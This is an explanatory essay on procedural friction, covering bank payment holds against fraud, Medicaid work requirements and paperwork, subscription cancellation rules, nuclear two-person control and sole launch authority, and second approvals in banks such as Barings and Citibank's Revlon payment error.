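Britain's delay power covers only sterling payments within the country, and the reimbursement duty also excludes international payments. Frontier Economics estimated that consumers' annual losses from scams that sent money to foreign accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The number of cases rose from 3,200 to 11,900. Fraudsters may have switched to foreign accounts because British ones became harder to use, but the consultancy could not establish how much of the rise this explained.

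Losses on payments to crypto exchanges, which the duty also excludes, rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period. These are rough estimates based on firms that cover 58% of the market. The rise began before the government's new measures were final, and losses have fallen slightly since October 2024. Both facts weaken the rise as evidence of displacement. The general figures for APP fraud already include some of these losses. The duty also excludes transfers between accounts at the same bank. Scam cases involving these transfers rose from under 2,000 in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025, though losses grew much less.

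The British policy could have produced a net loss if it displaced enough fraud. Frontier Economics put firms' added costs, apart from reimbursement, at £44 million to £56 million a year. Subtracting these from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million, without counting the inconvenience to honest customers. If the policy had caused the entire £39 million rise in international scams, the result would have been a net loss of £10 million to £22 million.

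That is an extreme assumption, since better checks on outgoing payments may also have prevented some international scams. Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative, because growth in online payments and fraudsters' use of AI would probably have increased fraud without the policy. It could not measure that increase either, so the size of the net benefit, and possibly its existence, depends on two quantities that nobody has been able to estimate.

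## Paperwork and cancellation hurdles that harm the people they slow

A bank that holds a suspicious payment is usually trying to protect the customer's money, though it may be wrong about her. Other institutions gain when people give up. A company keeps charging a subscriber who can't figure out how to cancel, and a government spends less when people who qualify for a benefit don't claim it. The obstacle is usually work rather than time, and like the abortion rules that require two trips, it can stop people who have not changed their minds.

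### Sludge and administrative burden

The economist Richard Thaler called such obstacles sludge in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018). A nudge, an idea he developed with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, helps people choose well without taking any options away, while sludge makes wise decisions harder. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler defined sludge by two features, "friction and bad intentions." Sunstein's later definition leaves out the intentions, so it covers sludge that officials create by accident. This broader definition is more useful for judging a procedure, because a form that keeps a sick man from his insurance does the same damage whether or not its designer hoped he would give up.

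Public administration scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan use the term administrative burden for the difficulties people face when they deal with the state. They divide it into learning costs (finding out that a programme exists and whether you qualify), compliance costs (forms, documents, trips and fees) and psychological costs (such as stress and stigma).

The US Office of Management and Budget estimated that completing federal paperwork took 10.5 billion hours in fiscal year 2023, up from 10.34 billion the year before, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From cuts to costs*. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 11.6 billion hours. That is about 34 hours for each person in the country, though companies and other organisations do part of the work. Much of this paperwork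 has a good purpose, so the total is a poor measure of how much is unjustified.

Some people go without benefits because they never finish the form. *Administrative Burden* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that eligible Americans forgo more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year. Some may not want the help, but others probably don't know about it or can't face applying.

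### Arkansas's work requirement

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first state to introduce a work requirement in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Members aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work, training, community service or a similar activity, unless they were exempt, for example because they had a disability or were caring for a child. The state confirmed from its own records that about two-thirds of them met the requirement or were exempt. The rest had to report online every month, and anyone who missed three months in a year lost their coverage. About 18,000 people had lost it by the spring of 2019, when a federal judge halted the programme.

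Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019), in *Medicaid Work Requirements*, surveyed low-income adults by phone in Arkansas and three other southern states. They compared the age group targeted by the requirements with other age groups in Arkansas, then checked whether the same gap had appeared in the other three states.

| Share with Medicaid or similar subsidised coverage | 2016 | 2018 | Change in points |
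|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, ages 30–49 | 70.5% | 63.7% | −6.8 |
| Arkansas, other ages | 51.8% | 55.7% | +3.9 |
| Other three states, ages 30–49 | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |
| Other three states, other ages | 46.2% | 44.9% | −1.3 |

Relative to other ages, coverage in the target age group fell by 10.7 points in Arkansas and rose by 2.7 points in the comparison states. The difference is 13.4 points, or 13.2 after adjustment for education, sex and similar factors. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.2 to 23.3 points, but the state's figures support the estimate. Arkansas had removed nearly 17,000 people by December 2018, about 12% of the roughly 140,000 low-income adults in the age group. The share with no insurance rose by 7.1 points, so many of those who lost Medicaid found no other insurance.

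Most of the people who lost coverage had probably met the requirement or qualified for an exemption. In the survey, only 3.9% of the target group, or about 5,500 people, had no qualifying activity or exemption. Even if Arkansas had removed all of them, about two-thirds of the 17,000 removals would have been mistakes. This estimate relies on self-reports, and the state might not have accepted every claim from the 43% of the group who said they were disabled. But for every removal to have been correct, about a fifth of those people would have had to be fit for work and have no other qualifying activity or exemption.

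People's accounts of the reporting system also suggest confusion rather than refusal to work. A third of those with coverage had heard nothing about the policy, and 44% of the target group did not know whether it applied to them. Only about half of the people the state had told to report did so regularly. Those who did not report most often said they believed they did not meet the requirement, but judging by their other answers, all 22 who gave this reason did meet it. About a third of those not reporting lacked internet access, and until December people could report only online.

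The policy did not detectably increase employment. Employment fell by an estimated 1.1 points, but the range ran from a fall of 8.7 to a rise of 6.5, so the survey alone can't rule out a modest gain. Still, a rule can't put many more people to work if nearly everyone it covers already qualifies. Sommers, Chen and colleagues surveyed people again in late 2019 for *Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* and still found no increase. Coverage had mostly recovered by then because the court had halted the requirement.

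Losing coverage for even a few months can do harm. Among the 117 people in the target age group who had lost coverage during the previous year, 56% had delayed care because of the cost and 64% had delayed taking medicine. Both rates were significantly higher than among those who stayed covered. Some would have lost Medicaid even without the work requirement, so it did not cause all of the harm. The requirement cost an estimated $26.1 million to set up and run, or about $1,450 for each person removed.

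### The national requirement

In 2025, Congress extended Medicaid work requirements to 43 states and the District of Columbia. Adults aged 19 to 64 in the affected parts of Medicaid will have to show that they do 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, with exemptions for groups such as parents of younger children and people too frail to work. States must have the system in place by 1 January 2027.

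CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicaid, defends the policy in *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026) by arguing that work improves people's health and frees them from dependency. It values each extra hour of work at $24.84 and the time the worker gives up at $12.92, a net gain of $11.92. That gain depends on people working more, but the Congressional Budget Office does not expect a meaningful increase in employment, according to KFF's *CMS Requires More Restrictive Definition of Medical Frailty* (2026).

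The agency also expects many wrongful removals. According to a summary by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, the agency forecasts that 26% of people in the expanded part of Medicaid will be exempt and about 12% of the rest will lose coverage because they don't comply. A further 7% of those who comply or are exempt will lose it for administrative reasons. These figures imply that about 9% of the whole group will lose coverage for failing the requirement and about 6% because of paperwork, so about four in ten of those who lose coverage would be entitled to keep it. The agency expects enrolment to end up at least 3.1 million lower, so this would be about 1.3 million people.

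Nebraska started its Medicaid work requirement early, in May 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), the state refused to renew coverage for 533 people but found that only 43 of them had failed the requirement. The other 490 had not sent in the information. The state confirmed most members' eligibility from wage records and other databases without asking them for anything, and more than nine in ten of those due for renewal in July and August qualified. This is a much better result than Arkansas's, but automatic checks help people with a regular payslip more than those who do odd jobs for cash or look after a relative.

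New enrolments in Nebraska were also about 25% lower than expected, though applications had not fallen nearly as much. The economist Morgan Henderson suspects that applications now take longer to process because staff have more to check, and the state hired nobody to help. If he is right, the paperwork also delays people who fill in every form correctly.

In November 2026, after several states warned that they were not ready, the federal government let states delay removals and refusals until July 2027. States had until 11 December to decide, and about a dozen had said they would use the extra time. Iowa chose to start on 1 December. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement.

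### Cancelling a subscription

Many subscriptions renew until the customer cancels. American regulators call this a negative option, because the seller treats silence as consent. The FTC adopted a "click to cancel" rule in 2024 that would have required sellers to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. The rule would have covered all such sales in any medium and required sellers to get express informed consent, according to Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026).

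Present bias helps explain why a tiresome cancellation process can be so profitable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman pays $15 a month for a service she no longer uses, and that cancelling is as unpleasant to her as losing $40. Suppose also that she gives future losses only 0.7 times the weight of immediate ones (*β* = 0.7). Cancelling today feels like losing $40, while cancelling next month, after another payment, feels like losing 0.7 × $55, or $38.50. She puts it off, and next month she faces the same choice. In general, she will keep postponing if the effort is as unpleasant as losing more than *βm*/(1 − *β*), where *m* is the monthly fee. Here the threshold is $35. With the much milder bias that Imas and colleagues measured, a *β* of 0.91, it would be about $152. Few cancellation processes are that unpleasant, so forgetfulness and confusing pages probably matter at least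 as much as present bias.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule in July 2025, days before sellers had to comply with its main provisions. According to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*, the FTC had not done a preliminary regulatory analysis, an early study of costs and alternatives that its governing law requires for rules with an annual effect above $100 million. The FTC had first judged that the rule would fall below that figure, but an administrative law judge later disagreed. The court did not decide whether cancelling should be easy. The analysis is itself a form of procedural friction, meant to let businesses challenge the FTC's figures and suggest cheaper alternatives, and enforcing the requirement left their customers with the old obstacles to cancelling.

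Two months later, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC lawsuit over Prime, its delivery and streaming subscription. The FTC accused the company of signing people up without proper consent and deliberately making it hard to cancel. Amazon staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The payment included a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing, but it had to provide an easy way to cancel.

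In May 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress that taking offenders to court protects consumers better than spending years on a rule, according to Steptoe's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking, Seeks Comments by April 13, 2026* (2026). The size of the penalty in the Amazon settlement supports his view, but the FTC sued in 2023, so customers waited more than two years for an outcome that binds only Amazon.

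The rule now in force dates from 1973 and covers only plans such as product-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and ships it unless the customer declines. In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking by publishing a notice without a draft rule and asking whether a new rule was needed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026).

### Prompts and limits that protect

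Technology companies have also made their products slightly less convenient to protect people. Twitter tested a prompt that asked people to reconsider a post its software had flagged as offensive. In a randomised experiment reported in *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022), users who could receive the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those who could not. People cancelled the post after 9% of prompts, revised it after 22% and sent it unchanged after 69%. The effect is small, but anyone who still wants to post needs only one more tap.

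Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to open an article before sharing it. In 2020 the company announced that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing this prompt. The figure is Twitter's own and counts articles opened, which people may not have read.

In April 2020, WhatsApp began limiting users to forwarding a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded many times. The company reported a 70% fall in such messages. This fall did not show that fewer people believed false rumours, and the limit also slowed useful news. In a model by de Freitas Melo and colleagues (2019), forwarding limits delayed misinformation considerably but could not stop highly viral content from spreading through public groups.

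### How to tell protective friction from sludge

Asking who benefits when someone gives up helps distinguish harmful friction from protective friction. A victim who abandons a payment to a fraudster keeps her savings, whereas a company keeps charging a subscriber who gives up trying to cancel. The test isn't decisive, because friction that protects people can also benefit the institution. When a British bank stops a fraud, the victim keeps her money and the bank avoids having to reimburse her.

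Protective friction should also target the risky act. Twitter's prompt, for example, appeared only when its software flagged a post. Cancelling a subscription puts nobody at risk, so it is hard to justify any obstacle beyond a check that the request is genuine. Arkansas required monthly reports from the people it could not find in its databases, which is a poor way to identify people who don't work.

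Judging whether an obstacle screens out the right people requires data on those it stops. In the Utah abortion survey, most of the women who did not go ahead had been unsure from the start, whereas most of the people Arkansas removed seem to have qualified. A rule that appears well targeted can still mainly exclude people who move often or have no internet access.

People in an emergency also need a way to bypass the procedure. In Oregon, doctors can waive the waiting period for assisted dying for patients who would die before it ended. Under the national Medicaid work requirement, people have 30 days to show that they qualify and can reapply at any time after losing coverage. These provisions do little for someone who needs insulin this week, unless a clerk can restore her coverage immediately.

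Finally, somebody has to measure the results, including how many people gave up and whether giving up was the right outcome for them. Most of what is known about wrongful removals in Arkansas comes from academics who surveyed people by phone. An institution that profits from an obstacle has little reason to collect these figures, so a regulator may have to require it to.

### When paperwork stops fraud or error

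Supporters of paperwork reasonably reply that checks on benefit claims reduce fraud and honest mistakes, which waste money meant for people in need. Without proof of income, some people would claim benefits they were not entitled to, and public support for the programme might suffer. A seller also has good reason to confirm that the person closing an account is its owner.

Removing an eligible person saves as much money as removing an ineligible one, so a fall in spending does not show that the paperwork works. Supporters of the national work requirement expect it to cut Medicaid spending by $300 billion over a decade, but some of those savings would come from removing people who qualify. It would be better to count both the eligible and the ineligible people removed, as with payment holds. A check is worth having only if the savings from removing ineligible people exceed the harm to eligible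 people plus the cost of running the check.

Extra paperwork should be compared with the next best check rather than with no check. If a state can confirm most people's eligibility from wage records, the benefit of extra forms is limited to screening out ineligible people whom the records would have missed.

Nebraska's figures don't show how many of the 533 people it refused to renew had failed the requirement. The share could be anywhere from 8%, if only the 43 did, to 100%, if none of the other 490 qualified. The state could narrow this range cheaply by picking 100 of the 490 at random, phoning them and checking their work and health records. It should also audit some of the people it approved, since a dishonest applicant may be better at filling in forms than an honest one who is ill.

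## Two-person control of nuclear weapons

Because nobody can undo a nuclear explosion, the United States uses procedural friction to control its nuclear weapons, much of it by requiring a second person to be present or to agree. It also wants to be able to fire the weapons within minutes. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and must never detonate otherwise.

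Any safeguard that stops a rogue officer could also block a legitimate order. Engineers can avoid part of this problem. American warheads contain switches that respond only to a signal pattern that lightning or a short circuit is extremely unlikely to produce, and other parts that fail early in a fire and disable the weapon. These features protect against accidents while barely slowing an authorised launch. It is harder to do the same with people, because the freedom to refuse a bad order also lets them refuse a good one.

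### Never alone with a weapon

The two-person rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must have passed security and medical screening, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the weapons, has applied much the same standard to its own work on them. The US Air Force counts it as a violation if a lone person in a restricted area has the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if she touches nothing.

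Under the two-person rule, a technician with a grudge needs an accomplice, and a trained colleague can catch an honest mistake. The rule requires more labour but adds little delay, because the two people work side by side.

When the United States assigns nuclear weapons to NATO allies, units from two countries must act before a weapon can be used. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), an American unit keeps the weapon and hands it to the allied unit only after valid orders arrive through both the NATO and the American chains of command.

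Control of nuclear weapons was once much weaker. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook by the security engineer Ross Anderson, quotes a report by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. On a German runway, inspectors found an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and an 18-year-old American sentry guarding it with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

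Launching a missile also takes more than one person. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that in the old Titan II silos, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to operate both. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the present system for land-based missiles. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. The officers in a crew turn their keys together to "vote" for a launch, and votes from two of the five crews are enough.

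An unauthorised launch would therefore need at least four officers in two places, and codes that arrive with a genuine order. This protects well against a rogue crew, but the crews have little power to stop a genuine order, which succeeds even if three of the five refuse. If each crew independently had a one-in-five chance (an invented figure) of refusing or being out of action, at least two would still vote to launch 99.3% of the time.

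### Coded locks

Two people in the same unit may panic together, and an attacker may overpower both. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code, which the troops guarding the weapon need not know. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American forces. The memorandum is dated 6 June, four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although *Nuclear Command and Control* presents the decision as a response to that crisis. Kennedy had stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install locks, according to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*.

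Wiesner told Kennedy that a lock could stop a single "psychotic", meet the legal requirement of American control, prevent troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, or make a stolen weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably stop the lone individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. Making a stolen weapon useless would require a mechanism that destroyed it if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

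Military leaders resisted the locks, and according to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Their objection had some merit, since the batteries in early locks sometimes ran down without warning and left weapons that nobody could unlock. Wiesner answered that commanders at any level could hold the unlocking number. In an emergency, the government could give it to the American custodian on the spot and restore the previous readiness. Doing so would also remove most of the protection. The National Security Council nevertheless gave the project the highest national priority in March 1963, in its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*.

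A lock protects only if the people who control the code want it to. In *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, Elliott (2005) repeats a claim by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, that the Strategic Air Command set the codes on all Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the locks would not delay a launch, and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied the claim.

Britain gave its submarine crews more freedom because its government worried that they could not retaliate if they needed a code from the country's leaders and an enemy had killed those leaders. The officers keep the arming material in safes on board, along with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons, and they can fire if they agree.

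### One person gives the order

The president alone may order the use of American nuclear weapons, and no American rule requires anyone else to agree. Sole authority began as a check on the military. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman barred further atomic attacks without his express permission, and in 1948 he said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. As Soviet forces became able to strike quickly, speed became its main justification. President Eisenhower let certain commanders use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him, but later presidents withdrew such permissions, apparently ending the last of them in 1992.

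Today the president would normally consult advisers before ordering a strike, but he does not have to, and he can overrule all of them. He proves his identity with a code from a card. A command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon, can then send the order within about a minute, and launch crews compare the codes in the order with those in their safes. These checks confirm that the order is genuine but do not require anyone to judge whether it is wise.

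Members of the armed forces must refuse unlawful orders, but a crew in an underground bunker cannot know why an order was given. Knight-Boyle concludes that only senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to object. Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told her he would have questioned an order that came without a crisis, and that he could not imagine officers simply carrying out an illegal one. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, worries more about a president who behaves erratically during a war, when it is easier to argue that a strike is lawful.

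In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him, on the grounds that a launch officer did not need to know. This position had some logic, because an enemy might doubt that the missiles would be launched if every officer first had to be satisfied about the president's state of mind. But Hering was asking whether anyone checked, and no rule required anyone to do so.

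Senior officials have sometimes tried to fill this gap. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told military officials to check any nuclear order with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers to call him if President Trump gave such an order. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch, and their subordinates would not have had to wait for their response.

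### Should someone else have to agree?

Most current proposals cover only a first strike, in which the United States would use nuclear weapons before an enemy did. A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require congressional approval. In May 2025, Representative Scott Peters proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify to Congress that the president's order is valid and lawful. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman propose requiring certification from both the defence secretary and the attorney general, except when the country is under attack.

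The main argument for requiring a second person's consent is that any one person can be ill, drunk, misinformed or overcome by emotion. President Reagan doubted that anyone could reason properly with six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen. A first strike usually allows more time, so asking someone else need not do much harm. In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president's sole authority.

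Knight-Boyle nevertheless rejects a general two-person rule for the president. She argues that giving an unelected official a veto over the commander-in-chief would probably be unconstitutional, and that a presidential appointee might not be independent. If the second official were dead or unreachable, the country might be unable to respond to an attack.

The last objection has little force against a rule that covers only first strikes, and a list of deputies would weaken that objection further. The worry about independence is more serious, but Schlesinger tried to intervene even though Nixon had appointed him. It would also be hard to decide when the rule applied. A president who believed that an enemy was about to launch might call his order a response to an attack, and officers would have to settle a legal dispute during a crisis. A rule limited to peacetime would avoid much of this difficulty,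 but it would not cover the wartime case that worries Weaver most.

Another option is to delay a launch instead of requiring a second person's approval. Former defence secretary William Perry and the policy analyst Tom Collina want to take land-based missiles off high alert so that a president could not launch them within minutes in response to a false alarm. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when technicians restart them. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whoever finished first would be tempted to strike. Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best arrangement as long as nuclear weapons exist.

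### The submarine B-59 and the flight from Minot

The best-known case of someone preventing nuclear use by withholding consent comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. In the familiar version, which *Nuclear Command and Control* follows, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three senior officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

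Historians dispute much of this story, which depends heavily on Vadim Orlov, a radio-intercept officer on board who told it decades later. Orlov said that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but calmed down after talking to Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface. He was describing a conversation rather than a formal veto. Arkhipov himself placed the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft fired near it. Other veterans have doubted that Savitsky came so close to using the torpedo. It is also unclear whether the rules required the consent of Arkhipov, who was chief of staff of the whole submarine group and happened to be travelling on B-59.

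Even if nobody voted, Arkhipov, who was calmer, may have helped the frightened captain reconsider. This is evidence for having a second person nearby, but weaker evidence for formal rules, because another officer in Arkhipov's place might have agreed with the captain.

In 2007, several checks failed one after another, and a bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six cruise missiles carrying live warheads instead of dummies. Handlers had checked the missiles against an outdated schedule. The ground crew did not wait for the inspection to finish, and did not look through the small windows that would have shown which warheads were real. The driver called in the missiles' identification numbers, but nobody at the control centre checked them. The navigator did not look at the wing that held the live missiles. The aircraft stood unguarded in Louisiana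 for nine hours, and the warheads were missing for 36 hours in all.

The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. The two-person rule could do little to help, because people who think a warhead is a dummy don't know the rule applies.

### When checkers miss the same errors

Five checkers who each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only once in 100,000 times, but only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an out-of-date schedule misleads everyone who uses it in 2% of cases. All five will then miss at least 2% of errors, 2,000 times as many as if their mistakes were independent, and a sixth checker with the same schedule will not catch the errors it causes.

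For two checkers, let *p* be the probability that each misses an error and *c* the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they always miss the same errors. Both miss an error with probability

*p*² + *c* · *p*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1% and *c* is 0.3, the chance that both checkers miss an error is about 0.31%, roughly thirty times the 0.01% for independent checkers. When the first checker misses an error, the second also misses it about 31% of the time, instead of 1%. The second checker is still well worth having, because she catches more than two-thirds of the errors the first one misses. The same arithmetic applies to two signatures on a payment or two AI systems that check each other's work.

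The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in a 2004 article on nuclear security that adding backups can make a system more dangerous. An extra part or person can introduce a common-cause failure, as when an additional guard is a thief who helps others get past security. People may also shirk because they expect someone else to catch mistakes, which fits what happened at Minot. Managers who believe they have made a system safer may also take bigger risks with it.

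Sagan's point about guards depends on what each guard can do alone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten guards each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupt. If any guard can open the vault alone, there is about a 1% chance that a corrupt guard can open it. If it takes two, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about one in 22,000. The two-person rule answers this objection fairly well, unless corrupt guards recruit their colleagues.

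Shirking and shared mistakes need a different remedy. Weapon designers typically use two different safety switches with different codes, so that a flaw in one is less likely to disable the other. Human checkers can also work from different information. At Minot, one person could have compared serial numbers while another looked at the warheads. Overconfidence is harder to prevent, but an organisation could plant harmless errors and count how often each checker missed them and how often both did. It could then estimate *c* from those counts.

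### What a record without disaster can show

As far as is publicly known, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident or without authorization. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, counts 32 American accidents in which a weapon's conventional explosives burned or detonated, or radioactive material escaped. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

The absence of a nuclear explosion in 32 accidents is reassuring, but that is far too few accidents to test the official design limit of a one-in-a-million chance per accident. If the accidents were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is still about 9% per accident. It would take about three million accidents without an explosion to bring that bound down to one in a million. Donnell acknowledges that no number of destructive tests could show that a weapon meets the limit either, which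 is why engineers try to design weapons that fail safely in any accident.

In one near miss in 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding with full force.

The same caution applies to deliberate misuse. Eighty years without an unauthorised nuclear explosion are compatible, at the same 95% limit, with a constant risk of up to about 3.7% a year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that. It also cannot show how much the two-person rule has contributed, since screening and coded locks protect the same weapons and nobody knows how many people would otherwise have tried to misuse them.

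### Human control in American and Chinese policy

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China repeated its long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, a pledge the United States has not made.

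Biden and Xi's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons rules out a launch decided by a machine, but it does not require a second person to agree. The Pentagon's 2024 report to Congress on nuclear strategy reaffirmed the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, so an American president could order a first strike against the advice of everyone consulted without breaking the commitment.

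## Second approvals in banks and double checks in hospitals

A bank employee usually cannot send a large payment without a colleague's approval. Under the maker-checker procedure, one employee (the maker) enters a transaction and another (the checker) has to release it before it takes effect. Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, offers the same arrangement to business customers for their own payments, and tells them that everybody makes a mistake sooner or later, however clever or well trained they are.

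Maker-checker is part of a broader principle called separation of duties. Columbia University's *Learn about Internal Controls Best Practices* lists six tasks that one person should never combine: starting a transaction, approving it, recording it, reconciling the balances, handling the assets and reviewing the reports. A clerk who did all six could pay an invented supplier and record the payment as a genuine expense. If colleagues did some of the tasks, she would need an accomplice. Separating the tasks also makes honest mistakes easier to find, because the person who reconciles the balances works from different figures than the person who approved the payment.

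### Barings and the missing back office

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of trading by Nick Leeson, who was both head trader and general manager of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. He was supposed to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which carries little risk because the trader buys on one exchange and sells on the other. Instead he bet on which way Japanese share and bond prices would move. He also ran the back office, which records and settles trades, so he could hide his losses in a secret account.

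Leeson's losses at Barings passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. Two months later they had reached £827 million, or £927 million with the cost of closing his positions, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). The bank's recorded capital was about £350 million. Its internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up running the back office, but management did not act. Barings might have survived its losses at the end of 1994, so a new back-office manager who investigated promptly could perhaps have saved it.

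Leeson also needed cash from London, because exchanges make traders deposit more money as their losses grow. Britain's finance minister, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that London sent the money without independently checking the requests (Hansard, 1995). Managers thought they were lending to clients, but did not ask why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against only £31 million of collateral. Some information about the secret account also reached London, but nobody analysed it. An inquiry in Singapore found that Barings' securities arm received daily details of the exchanges' demands for cash (*Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*).

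A separate back office would have made the fraud much harder, but people elsewhere in the bank already had enough information to become suspicious. They also had a reason not to question Leeson's profits, because doing so would cast doubt on the bank's bonuses. His supposedly riskless trades brought in over 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business, and the bank had set aside £102 million for bonuses in 1994.

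### Three people who misunderstood the same software

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to pay the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) explains that the payment was part of a restructuring that was awkward to process in Flexcube, the bank's loan software. Staff had to enter the payment as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then divert the principal to an internal account to keep it in the bank.

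Diverting the principal required changing three settings, but the maker changed only one. The trial court found that the checker and the more senior manager who gave final approval also believed one was enough. An on-screen warning showed that money would leave the bank, but not how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning gave them no reason to stop. Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million of its own money and did not notice until the next day.

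In the earlier formula for correlated checkers, *c* was close to 1 for this kind of error, so a fourth approver who understood Flexcube the same way would not have helped. Someone who ignored the settings and compared the total outgoing payment with the interest due would have seen that the payment was more than a hundred times too large.

The bank was also preparing notices to tell the lenders about the payment. Lowenstein Sandler (2021), a law firm, reports that the trial judge contrasted the rigorous checks on the wire transfers with the looser controls on these notices. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million. The judge ruled in their favour in 2021, but an appeals court overturned his decision, and Citibank settled with all ten remaining lenders in December 2022, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

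### The trader who overrode hundreds of warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs what each person involved could see.

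| Check | What the person saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order | −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected apart from the minus sign | The trader continued |
| Limit warnings | The first 18 of 711 messages, unless the trader scrolled down | The trader overrode every warning that allowed it |
| Final confirmation | A total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Monitoring desk | 284 alerts about large orders, then a wave of suspended orders | The desk did not escalate them |
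| Second monitoring team | Eight of the alerts, because its system filtered out the rest | The team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order |
| Separate risk system | A negative position of $800 million, growing fast, instead of the expected positive one | The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order |

One missing price feed disabled two of these checks. Without a price, the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 and got −58 million, a figure familiar to the trader. It also could not calculate the order's total value, which it needed for the warning about overall size. Other fields on the screen showed the right total, but the trader did not look at them.

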